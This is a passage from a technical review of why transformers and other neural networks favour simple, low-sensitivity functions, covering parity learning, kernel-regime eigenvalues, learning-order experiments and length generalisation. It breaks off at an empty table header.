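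On simple target functions, networks with a standard deviation of 8 made far more errors than those with a standard deviation of 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random among all functions that fit the training strings did no better than chance on any target.

Even the network with large weights had a strong bias towards simple functions. By the paper's estimate, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about a thousand functions of complexity 30 for every one of complexity 20. If each function of complexity 30 is a thousand times less probable than each one of complexity 20, the two groups have the same total probability. If the difference is smaller,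 the more complex group has the higher total.

With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity, as this cancellation predicts. In the published version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) write that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. That wording is stronger than in the 2023 version, which describes the total probability as nearly flat, but the experiment does show that a weaker prior leads to worse generalisation on simple targets.

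It also shows that neural networks do not automatically have a useful bias. In tanh networks the bias depends on the scale of the weights, while in ReLU networks the scale hardly matters. Paren (2026) reports in *Sometimes less is more* that Teney and colleagues traced the bias in 2024 to activation functions, residual connections and layer normalisation. In 2025 they designed activation functions that make networks prefer complex functions. It is therefore defensible to claim that networks built from common parts share the bias, but not that all neural networks do. Some of the bias in transformers could come from parts they share with other networks, since they contain all three components that Teney and colleagues named.

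### Low-degree products in the kernel regime

Another line of work describes simplicity by frequency. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that Rahaman and colleagues, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), found that ReLU networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, a tendency known as spectral bias. A function on bit strings can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits, where products of more bits correspond to higher frequencies.

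*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for transformers in the kernel regime, where a network is so wide that training can change its outputs a great deal while hardly moving any single parameter. The network then behaves like a fixed kernel, a function K(x, y) that determines how much correcting the answer for x also changes the answer for y. Each product of bits has an eigenvalue under the kernel, and gradient descent learns products with larger eigenvalues faster.

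Their Proposition 2.1 covers transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax. For strings of −1s and +1s, the kernel depends only on the share of positions where x and y agree. All products of k bits therefore have the same eigenvalue μₖ, and these eigenvalues satisfy

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ …  and  μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

A small calculation shows why even and odd sizes form separate chains. Let y be the string of all +1s, so that K depends only on m, the average of the bits of x. For three bits,

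m² = 1/3 + 2/9 (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

m³ = 7/27 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 6/27 x₁x₂x₃.

Since the square of a bit is 1, even powers of m contain only products of an even number of bits, and odd powers only products of an odd number. Within each power, products of fewer bits have larger coefficients. The same ordering holds for any kernel that adds up powers of m with non-negative weights, but the weight of the even powers relative to the odd ones can vary.

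For this reason Vasudeva and her co-authors call the bias "weak". A kernel equal to m² satisfies both chains of inequalities even though its eigenvalue for single bits is zero, which means it could learn x₁x₂ but never FIRST. The inequalities also allow ties, and the gap can be small even when they are strict. With a kernel equal to m³, FIRST has an eigenvalue of 7/27 and three-bit PARITY has 6/27, so the network would learn them at almost the same speed.

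The proposition fits the view of a shared bias better than it fits the architectural explanation. Its proof builds on work by Yang and Salman on the spectra of neural networks in general. It also leaves out softmax, so it does not rely on attention weights that sum to one, which Hahn's dilution argument requires. However, the kernel regime only roughly approximates ordinary training. When Mingard and colleagues applied the kernel version of gradient descent to their handwritten digits, the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 per cent of ordinary training runs.

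### Random transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the priors of transformers and LSTMs directly by measuring the sensitivity of randomly initialised networks, mostly on strings of 20 bits. They drew parameters in four ways: uniformly between −10 and 10, from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, and with the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialisation, a common scheme that gives wider networks smaller weights. With 256 hidden units, their Xavier normal scheme has a standard deviation of 1/16, so the other Gaussian's is 160 times as large.

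Under the wide distributions, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still less so than random functions. Under both Xavier schemes, which are close to what people use in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and transformers were only somewhat less sensitive than LSTMs.

The large gap may not come from dilution. Bhattamishra and colleagues noticed that their random transformers behaved much like transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads a single position. Large weights would produce this effect by making the attention scores differ widely. Hahn's argument instead concerns attention spread thinly over the whole string. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest a different possible cause. Hard-attention transformers can compute only the functions computed by fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, and such circuits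 have low average sensitivity.

When weights were drawn from a uniform distribution, transformers became less sensitive as they got wider or the strings got longer. LSTMs did not become much less sensitive, and remained highly sensitive on strings of up to 200 bits. Adding layers made both architectures more sensitive, but transformers with 12 layers were still less sensitive than recurrent networks with one.

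The researchers sampled ten million small LSTMs and ten million transformers with random parameters and checked how often they computed PARITY on strings of five bits. About 1 in 30,000 LSTMs did, and no transformer did. With 95 per cent confidence, the transformers' rate is therefore below about 3 in ten million, which is at least a hundred times lower than the LSTMs' rate. The sample is too small to show whether PARITY is rarer among random transformers than among uniformly random functions on five bits, where its rate is about 1 in four billion. PARITY has the highest possible sensitivity, but a recurrent network needs to store only one bit to compute it. The LSTM result therefore suggests that random networks of different types can favour different kinds of simple function.

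A small gap at initialisation can also become larger by the end of training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size, both with Xavier normal initialisation, on sets of 1,000 40-bit strings with random labels. They used 15 sets, with 100 models for each, and trained until the networks fitted every label. The transformers consistently ended with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Training itself might widen the gap, but so might considering only functions that fit the data, because two priors that differ little on average may still differ greatly among the rare functions that fit 1,000 random labels.

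### Trained networks on images and text

Images and text have no exact equivalent of flipping a bit, so Vasudeva and colleagues add Gaussian noise to one token at a time and record how often the network's predicted class changes. A token is a small square patch in an image, or the vector that represents a word or part of a word in text. The image comparisons use networks with similar accuracy, and the main results are for sensitivity on the training data. The noise level varies between image datasets, so the figures below are comparable within a row but not between rows.

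| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | ViT-small 0.0050, ViT-simple 0.0014 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | ViT-small 0.0098 | convolutional network 0.0453, fully connected networks 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| ImageNet, large pretrained networks | ViT/L-16 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
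| MRPC, pairs of sentences | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP, pairs of questions | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

Transformers have the lowest sensitivity in every row, but the ratio varies widely. The LSTM is 75 times as sensitive as RoBERTa on MRPC and three times as sensitive on QQP. On ImageNet, the two large pretrained networks differ by a factor of only 1.8. Two convolutional networks differ by more than that on CIFAR-10, where DenseNet-121 is more than four times as sensitive as ResNet-18. None of the networks is a large language model, and the RoBERTa models had no pretraining.

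Vision transformers divide an image into patches, which might make them unusually tolerant of noise confined to one patch. ConvMixer is a control for this because it also works on patches but uses convolutions instead of attention. On CIFAR-10 it was about as sensitive as ResNet-18, so processing patches does not by itself produce the low sensitivity. ConvMixer and vision transformers also differ in other ways, so the result does not show that attention is the cause.

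In a more specific test on text, Vasudeva and her co-authors replaced the softmax in RoBERTa's attention with a ReLU, so the attention weights no longer had to sum to one. Sensitivity fell slightly, to 0.001 on MRPC and 0.02 on QQP. Softmax averaging is therefore not necessary for low sensitivity in these models, which counts against explaining the bias by dilution alone. The researchers suggest that softmax may raise sensitivity by concentrating attention on a few tokens.

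The two architectures also differ in which tokens affect them most. LSTMs were most sensitive to noise near the end of the text, which they read last. RoBERTa's sensitivity was more even, apart from peaks at the special token that marks the start of the text and collects information from the rest. This fits their designs, since an LSTM passes information from early tokens through many updates of its stored state, while attention can reach every position directly.

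The size of the gap depends on how researchers add the noise. With weaker noise spread over the whole input, ResNet-18 was 2.1 times as sensitive as ViT-small on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.5 times under noise in single patches. On QQP the ratio was 2.2 instead of 3. Vasudeva and colleagues prefer the token-by-token measure because it separates transformers more clearly from other architectures. A better reason to prefer it is that it is closer to the original definition for bit strings, since a measure chosen for showing a larger difference cannot also establish how large that difference is.

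Transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs on some text tasks but not on others. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both to classify the sentiment of sentences from SST and reviews from IMDB, and the transformers were no less sensitive than the LSTMs. Their study differs from that of Vasudeva and colleagues in its datasets and in how it applies noise. Vasudeva and colleagues normalise the token vectors before adding noise, so that a model with larger vectors does not look more robust because the noise is relatively smaller. But Bhattamishra and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, replacing whole words with random ones, and the transformers were still no less sensitive.

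### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons on noisy parities

Paren compared a small GPT-style transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network with several layers, in more than 50,000 training runs on artificial data. Each input contained one or more features, which were blocks of bits whose label depended on the parity of a secret half of the bits. An 18-bit feature therefore had nine relevant bits and an average sensitivity of 9. Features with more bits had lower availability, meaning they were harder for networks to learn. Paren lowered a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it agreed with the label, by flipping one relevant bit in some examples.

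The transformer and the MLP were not closely matched. At the standard setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It also used weight decay, gradient clipping and dropout (which switches off random units during training), while the MLP used none of these. The transformer's learning rate was 0.0001, and the MLP's was 0.0003. Paren presents the experiments as a study of how the two types of network behave, not as a contest between them.

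With a single noise-free feature and 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples and 22-bit features from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. When every example was new, it failed completely on features of 12 bits or more. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit features, with the number of training steps either fixed at 10,000 or scaled to 1.25 times the number of examples. Scaled training uses each example about 320 times.

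| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Scaled steps: training accuracy | Scaled steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.817 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.594 | 0.549 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 240,000 | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All new | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – |

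With 2,400 examples and a fixed number of training steps, the transformer memorised the training set and did not generalise. With 80,000 examples it could not fit even the training set, but with ten times as many steps it learned the feature perfectly. The failure at 80,000 examples therefore came from slow optimisation, not from a limit on what the transformer can learn. At 8,000 examples both settings use the same number of steps, so the differences in that row show how much results vary between runs.

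Because of the slowdown, Paren changed the schedule, training the transformer on a tenth of the 80,000 examples first and then on all of them. Of the three schedules tried, the one that used the smaller set for 90 per cent of the steps worked best. In another test, a transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times the data for twice as many steps, did worse than the original.

Paren argues that more varied data slows the transformer even when the steps scale with the data. On 22-bit features, training accuracy was 0.904 with 24,000 examples and 0.771 with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. This evidence is less clear, because test accuracy rose from 0.597 to 0.702 with the larger dataset. Much of the higher training accuracy on the smaller dataset must have come from memorising, which is easier with fewer examples. Paren suggests that varied data weakens the gradient signal that attention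 uses to find the relevant bits, but this is still a hypothesis.

When features were noisy, the MLP often memorised the noise, while the transformer more often learned the underlying parity. Low predictivity hurt the transformer relatively less than the MLP, but a large number of bits hurt it more. These differences grew with dataset size.

The networks differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, which weakens some of these findings more than others. Having more parameters should not make large features harder to learn, and the contrast remained when the networks were much smaller. With new examples at every step, an MLP with 2,000 parameters learned parities of up to 18 bits, while a transformer with 40,000 struggled with 8. The transformer's lower learning rate is a more plausible cause of slow training, but at a rate of 0.0003 its accuracy still rose and then fell as the dataset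 grew. The result on noise is less secure because only the transformer had weight decay and dropout, which both discourage memorising and might account for part of its tolerance.

Paren also hid one strong feature, which always agreed with the label, among five weak ones, which each agreed 60 per cent of the time. The strong feature had between 2 and 14 bits, and each weak feature had 2, 4 or 6. If the errors of the weak features are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68 per cent of the time, so a network can do fairly well without finding the strong feature. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps, both the MLP and the transformer had trouble once the strong feature reached 10 bits, or 14 bits if the weak features had only two bits each. When trained on new examples at every step, the MLP improved throughout, but the transformer often got worse.

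Other combinations of features produced smaller or mixed differences. When Paren paired an 8-bit feature of predictivity 0.85 with a second feature of varying size and predictivity, the two networks behaved similarly, and both used the more predictive feature whenever they were trained on at least 80,000 examples. Another dataset had five features of 4 to 12 bits, with the larger ones more predictive. A narrow transformer reached almost 78 per cent accuracy from 8,000 examples, well above the best MLP, but the MLPs overtook the transformers on larger datasets.

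## The view that training dynamics and data decide what is learned

At each step, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. It therefore learns the patterns that produce a steep slope first, and may fit the data before it learns any others. Another explanation of the simplicity bias thus focuses on the order in which training finds patterns, and on the statistics of the data that create the slope, more than on how often random parameters compute a function. There is good evidence that networks regularly learn simple patterns before complex ones, both in small networks trained on bit strings and in language models with up to 12 billion parameters. But other kinds of network learn in much the same order, so this order explains little about how transformers differ from them.

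### Why a parity gives gradient descent so little to follow

Suppose the label y is the parity of two bits in a long random string. With bits written as +1 and −1, y = x₁x₂, and the learner has to find out which two bits matter. The correlation between x₁ and the label is the average of x₁ · x₁x₂. Since x₁² = 1, this is the average of x₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂, so neither relevant bit is more informative on its own than the irrelevant ones.

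With three relevant bits, the average of x₁y equals the average of x₂x₃, and the average of x₁x₂y equals the average of x₃. Both are zero. A learner that has found two of the three bits still predicts no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. The same holds for any k. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that only the product of exactly the right bits correlates with the label.

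Such correlations determine the gradient. For a linear model f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with error ½(f − y)², the gradient with respect to wᵢ is the average of (f − y)xᵢ, which equals wᵢ minus the average of xᵢy. For a parity of two or more bits, the average of xᵢy is zero, so gradient descent shrinks every weight towards zero regardless of which bits are relevant.

A nonlinear network can do better. Barak and colleagues analyse a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with loss −yf, where y is the label and f is the output. The unit is active when +1s outnumber −1s in the input, so its gradient depends on how the parity correlates with MAJORITY. With five-bit strings and two relevant bits, the slope of the loss is −3/16 for the two relevant weights and +1/16 for the other three, so gradient descent raises the relevant weights and lowers the others. With three relevant bits, every slope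 is zero, because the slopes depend on how MAJORITY correlates with products of two or four bits, and it correlates only with products of an odd number of bits. Shifting the unit's threshold restores a signal, but the paper's convergence theorem for ReLU networks covers only parities of an even number of bits.

The signal also shrinks as the input gets longer. For even k, the gap between the slopes for relevant and irrelevant bits is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting the gap takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. At 101 bits, ignoring constants, that is about a hundred examples for two relevant bits and a million for four.

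A more general lower bound comes from the statistical-query model, which Kearns introduced in 1993. In this model, the learner can't see individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some quantity over all examples, and the answer has a small error. For a quantity between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. If the answers can be off by 0.1, each query therefore gives information about at most 100 candidate parities. There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40, so a learner needs at least about 900 queries. For fixed k and a fixed error, this lower bound grows as n^k.

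The examples contain enough information to identify the parity long before that. After 24 labelled strings, the chance that any wrong set of four bits still fits is about half a per cent. Gaussian elimination can find a noise-free parity quickly by solving linear equations, but it works on individual examples, whereas gradient descent works on averages. The bound describes what to expect from ordinary networks with noisy gradients. It does not hold for every neural network, since specially built ones can simulate almost any efficient algorithm.

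### Progress behind a flat error curve

Ordinary networks come close to this limit. Barak and colleagues trained fully connected networks, transformers and several less common designs on parities of two, three or four bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every combination within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs, although the transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps needed to learn a parity of k bits in a string of n bits grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. In most designs the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

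The runs did not behave like a blind search that eventually gets lucky, although such a search could produce this kind of curve. None of a million runs finished far earlier than was typical, as some lucky searches would. Runs that shared their initial parameters finished at similar times even when they used different examples. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error was still flat. Barak and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions together, with k at least 3, the error stays above 49 per cent for almost all of training once strings are long.

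This is a problem for the idea that training resembles drawing random parameters until some fit. The chance that a random network correlates noticeably with a given sparse parity falls exponentially with n, so random drawing would take exponentially long, while the number of training steps grows only as a power of n. Both could still end with the same function, because random drawing would also find the parity eventually if the examples ruled out every other function. The difference in speed affects what a network learns when training stops early, or when several functions fit and gradient descent reaches one of them first.

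### Staircases

A high-degree term is much easier to learn when lower-degree terms lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown bits among d:

x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions have degree 3, and any linear method, including any fixed kernel, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn the second function, but not the first, from a number of examples proportional to d.

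A unit σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) with a smooth σ and all weights starting at zero shows why. Early in training, each weight moves in proportion to the average of y · xᵢ · σ′, where σ′ is the slope of σ at the unit's current input. At the start, σ′ is the same for every string, so how much each weight moves depends only on its bit's correlation with the label. For the staircase, that correlation is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the others, so w₁ starts to grow.

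Once w₁ is no longer zero, σ′ depends on x₁ and has the form a + bx₁. The average of y · x₂ · (a + bx₁) is b, because y contains x₁x₂, so w₂ also grows. σ′ then includes a multiple of x₁x₂, which combines with the x₁x₂x₃ term in y to move w₃. If y is x₁x₂x₃ alone, all the weights stay at zero. Small random initial weights give σ′ a small x₂x₃ term, but its size is proportional to w₂w₃, which is only about 1/d when the weights have typical size 1/√d.

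The general condition is that the products in a function can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This condition is necessary for learning from order d examples, and sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets it despite having degree 4. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has only degree 2 but fails it, because x₃x₄ adds two new bits at once. When both functions are scaled so that their squared coefficients add up to 1, their average sensitivities are 1.6 and about 1.67. Two functions can therefore be almost equally sensitive and still differ greatly in how fast a network learns them. The theorem applies to very wide two-layer networks trained on each example once, not to transformers.

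### Inputs that training never covers

If gradient descent learns low-degree terms first, it should favor them when several functions fit the training data equally well. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* by removing a whole class of inputs from training. For example, if x₁ is always +1 in the training strings, x₁x₂ and x₂ are equal on all of them, and we can tell which one the network has learned only by testing it on strings with x₁ = −1.

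The prediction is that the network learns the minimum-degree interpolator. Among all functions that fit the training data, this is the one with the least squared weight on products of the highest degree, with ties settled at the next degree down, and so on. Suppose three voters decide by majority, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is

1/2 (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

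which has degree 2 instead of 3. It agrees with MAJORITY on all six strings that occur. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it gives +1, and the true answer is −1.

Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers on all 15-bit strings outside the excluded class, ten times for each of three functions.

| Function | Excluded from training | What the transformer learned, approximately |
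|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃ | Strings with x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| x₁x₂ | Strings with x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits, in a circle | Strings with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | The same sum, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by terms of degree 2 or less |

The third function has a short description, "add up every product of three neighbours", but the transformers did not learn it exactly. They replaced the one product for which the data allowed a lower-degree substitute, even though this broke the symmetry. The bias here is therefore towards low degree rather than short descriptions. Fully connected networks showed a weaker form of the same bias and kept part of the higher-degree term.

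The proofs apply to simpler models than transformers. One such model is a network with a fixed, random first layer, in which only the output weights are trained. Each random unit has only a small component along any high-degree product of input bits, so the output weights must be large to express one, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. In this case, the low-degree bias comes from the random parameters and the training method together. It also depends on the activation function, since units that square their input do not favour single bits over pairs.

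In transformers, too, the bias depends on the experimental setup. When the string contained no irrelevant bits, the bias almost vanished for a four-bit parity with one bit held fixed. Abbe and colleagues also trained transformers with causal attention and no position vectors on 16-bit strings. The target was a two-bit parity, with one of the two bits held at +1. The minimum-degree solution dominated in six of eight placements of the two bits. In the other two, the networks put about half of the weight on the full product. Adding position vectors reduced the largest such share to 17 per cent. The result for encoders therefore doesn't automatically carry over to language models, which use causal attention. Hahn and Rofin say their theory of sharp solutions explains the low-degree bias, so the bias does not by itself favour training order over architecture as an explanation.

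A more direct test is to change the order of the data while keeping the network fixed. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of all 30 bits, starting with strings that contained at most one −1 and raising the limit one step at a time. The network learned the function with this curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

Strings with few −1s help because they turn a parity into a staircase. Suppose each bit has an average of μ instead of zero, and write xᵢ = μ + zᵢ. Then

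x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + μ(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

Single bits now correlate with the label, and each product adds only one bit to a smaller product. If a tenth of the bits are −1, their mean μ is 0.8 and the covariance between each relevant bit and the label is 0.23, compared with zero for balanced strings. The network and its initial distribution are unchanged, so the improvement must come from the data and their order.

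### Sensitivity during training

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tracked sensitivity while training transformers and LSTMs on data with random labels, which contain no simple pattern to find first. They used 20 datasets, each with 1,000 40-bit strings, and estimated sensitivity after every epoch. It rose throughout training for both architectures and ended lower in the transformers. Sensitivity also rose when the networks learned sparse functions and when they learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

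Part of this rise occurs because both architectures start with low sensitivity under the standard initialisation used in these experiments, which leaves more room for sensitivity to increase than to decrease. But the labels did not require an increase, because two of 1,000 random 40-bit strings are almost never one flip apart. A function that outputs yes only on the roughly 500 training strings labelled yes would fit perfectly, with a normalised sensitivity of at most about one in a billion. Both architectures learned much more sensitive functions. Training therefore starts from an insensitive function and makes it more sensitive while fitting the examples, to an extent that depends on the architecture, rather than finding the least sensitive function that fits.

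### Simple statistics first in images and text

Natural data have statistics of many orders. In images, the lowest orders are the average value of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels. In text, they are the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) and of adjacent pairs (bigrams). *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), an early study of image classifiers, concluded that a network first learns an essentially linear classifier and becomes more complex as training continues. Later researchers have studied which statistics a network relies on at each stage.

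Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, built artificial copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest copy kept only the mean and covariance of each class, and its images look like coloured noise. Two others came from image generators of increasing quality. For about the first 50 training steps, a convolutional network trained on the crudest copy classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. Early in training, the network trained on real photographs therefore used nothing in them beyond means and covariances. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the copy from the weaker generator and about 2,000 for the copy from the better one. Vision transformers showed the same pattern.

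Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real data and testing on artificial data. They altered images of one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another class. After about 1,000 steps, a convolutional network assigned more than 40 per cent of the altered images to that other class. This share later fell as the network came to rely on higher-order statistics.

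They ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies alone. The models' loss on unigram text reached its first low point before their loss on bigram text did, and this order held across random seeds. Both low points came between about 64 and 256 training steps. The loss then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, probably because the models had begun to infer the statistics of a passage from its earlier tokens. A bigram predictor uses only the latest token, so changing earlier tokens does not affect its output. A model that learns bigrams first therefore passes through a function with very low sensitivity to the context.

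Counting longer combinations directly is not feasible with a large vocabulary. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead trained attention networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. A network with n layers allows interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens. They used these networks to rewrite passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested it on the rewritten passages during training.

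| Largest group of interacting tokens in the test text | When the transformer's loss levelled off |
|---|---|
| 3 | After about 10,000 steps |
| 9 | After about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

The same order appeared on Wikipedia text and in a two-layer model trained to predict the next token. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling method may leave traces of the original passages in the rewritten ones. But the finding is supported by a controlled experiment on artificial sequences in which exactly four tokens interact. The loss of a three-layer network plateaued at the lowest value possible with pairs, then at the lowest value possible with triples, before the network learned the full interaction.

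Later work extends the result to models other than transformers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that, as training goes on, the predictions of both transformers and other language models correlate most strongly with longer and longer token sequences. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image generators also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

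The cause may lie partly in the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, suggests that networks may learn whatever occurs most often, and that patterns captured by low-order statistics are more common in nature. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) partly tests this by training transformers on a mixture of sequences in which the next token depends on either the last token or the last three. The transformers learned the short dependence even when only a small part of the mixture contained it. They took longer to learn the long one as the mixture became less balanced, though larger batches reduced the problem. The overall share of simple sequences therefore can't be the whole cause. Frequency could still matter in another way, because each particular run of three tokens recurs far less often than each single token. The strongest evidence would come from altering the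 training data of large models, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that this is usually too expensive.

The optimiser also matters. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for flat solutions. In its analysis, transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimisation learn the different directions in the data more evenly, which the paper describes as a weaker simplicity bias. Hahn and Rofin's theory, by contrast, associates flat solutions with low sensitivity, which is a form of simplicity. The two results are compatible because the paper measures simplicity by the order of learning, while the theory measures it by the function at the end of training.

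### PARITY in transformers and LSTMs

The order of learning does not explain the best-known difference between transformers and recurrent networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits across a range of settings, while transformers struggled to fit even the training strings. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, the transformers generalised well, but the LSTMs memorised the training set and scored close to 50 per cent on new strings.

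Both architectures received the same strings and labels. In both tasks, every group of bits smaller than the one that determines the label is uncorrelated with the label, so the correlation argument implies that both tasks should be hard. The statistical-query bound does not explain the results either, because it depends on the number of candidate functions. There are 91,390 parities of four bits among 40 but only one parity of all 40, so the bound gives no reason to expect full PARITY to be hard.

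*Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows how much learning can depend on the initial parameters. Gradient descent can learn full PARITY in a two-layer network if all first-layer weights start at 1. With random weights of +1 or −1, it can do better than chance on parities of almost all the bits. The paper proves that gradient descent fails on high-degree parities when the weights are Gaussian, for one common loss and gradients of limited precision. None of these networks is a transformer or an LSTM, but the results show that, for the same target and data, the initial weights can determine whether gradient descent has a useful gradient to follow.

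Architecture also affects how easily training finds a solution. For PARITY, an LSTM only has to learn to flip a stored bit at each 1, while a transformer has to find a sharp solution that works from averages. Architecture also changes the effect of data: more varied examples slowed Paren's transformer but helped the fully connected network. An explanation based on training dynamics therefore has to account for architecture.

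The LSTMs' failure on four-bit parities fits the dynamic view better. They reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training strings with functions far more sensitive than the target, so they had fitted the data before finding the parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues say it is unclear why LSTMs end up memorising and transformers do not.

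## Which sensitive functions transformers learn anyway

Transformers can compute highly sensitive functions if the input is short, if only a few of its bits matter, or if the model writes out intermediate results before it answers. The bias therefore doesn't completely rule out any particular function. But each of these cases has its own limit, and even language models that can write out steps fail on sensitive tasks when the input is tens of thousands of tokens long.

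### Short strings and few relevant bits

The theorems about sensitivity concern long strings, and 25 bits is short enough for some of Hahn and Rofin's runs on PARITY to succeed. The length at which training starts to fail depends on the set-up. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers with causal attention on strings of a single length, labelled only with the final parity. They learned PARITY at ten bits but not at 20. The failure at 20 may not be a firm limit, because the researchers tried the largest training set first and recorded a failure if none of 15 runs learned from it within 250,000 steps. A smaller set might have worked, as it sometimes did for Paren's transformers.

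Transformers also learn the parity of k bits in a longer string well when k is small, but they need much more training as k grows. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained four-layer transformers on parities of k secret bits in 30-bit strings. The number of examples a network processed before it first labelled every held-out string correctly grew exponentially with k.

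### Why PARITY fails on longer strings

A model generalises in length if it stays correct on inputs longer than those in its training data. Hahn and Rofin cite several experiments in which transformers failed to do this for PARITY, and two in which they succeeded for MAJORITY. Their theorem on sharpness implies that a PARITY solution must be exact to work at every length. A small calculation shows how an inexact solution can go unnoticed in training.

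Suppose a network overestimates the share of ones by 1 per cent. To compute PARITY, it multiplies the share by the length, rounds to a whole number and checks whether that number is even. At 25 bits, the estimated count is off by at most 0.25, so rounding always gives the correct count. At 201 bits, a typical string has about 100 ones and the estimate rounds to one too many, so nearly every answer is wrong. For MAJORITY, the network only has to compare the estimated share with one half. With the same 1 per cent error, it is wrong at 201 bits only for strings with exactly 100 ones, about 6 per cent of the total.

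However, low sensitivity does not guarantee success on longer inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a model reads a list of updates to variables and gives their final values. The paper measures sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Tasks that add to variables or swap them are much more sensitive, because these updates preserve a variable's history, whereas overwriting the variable erases it.

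The researchers compared architectures by training models with 275 million parameters from scratch on lists of 8 to 256 updates and testing them on lists of up to 64,000. The table compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network.

| Kind of update | Median sensitivity | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
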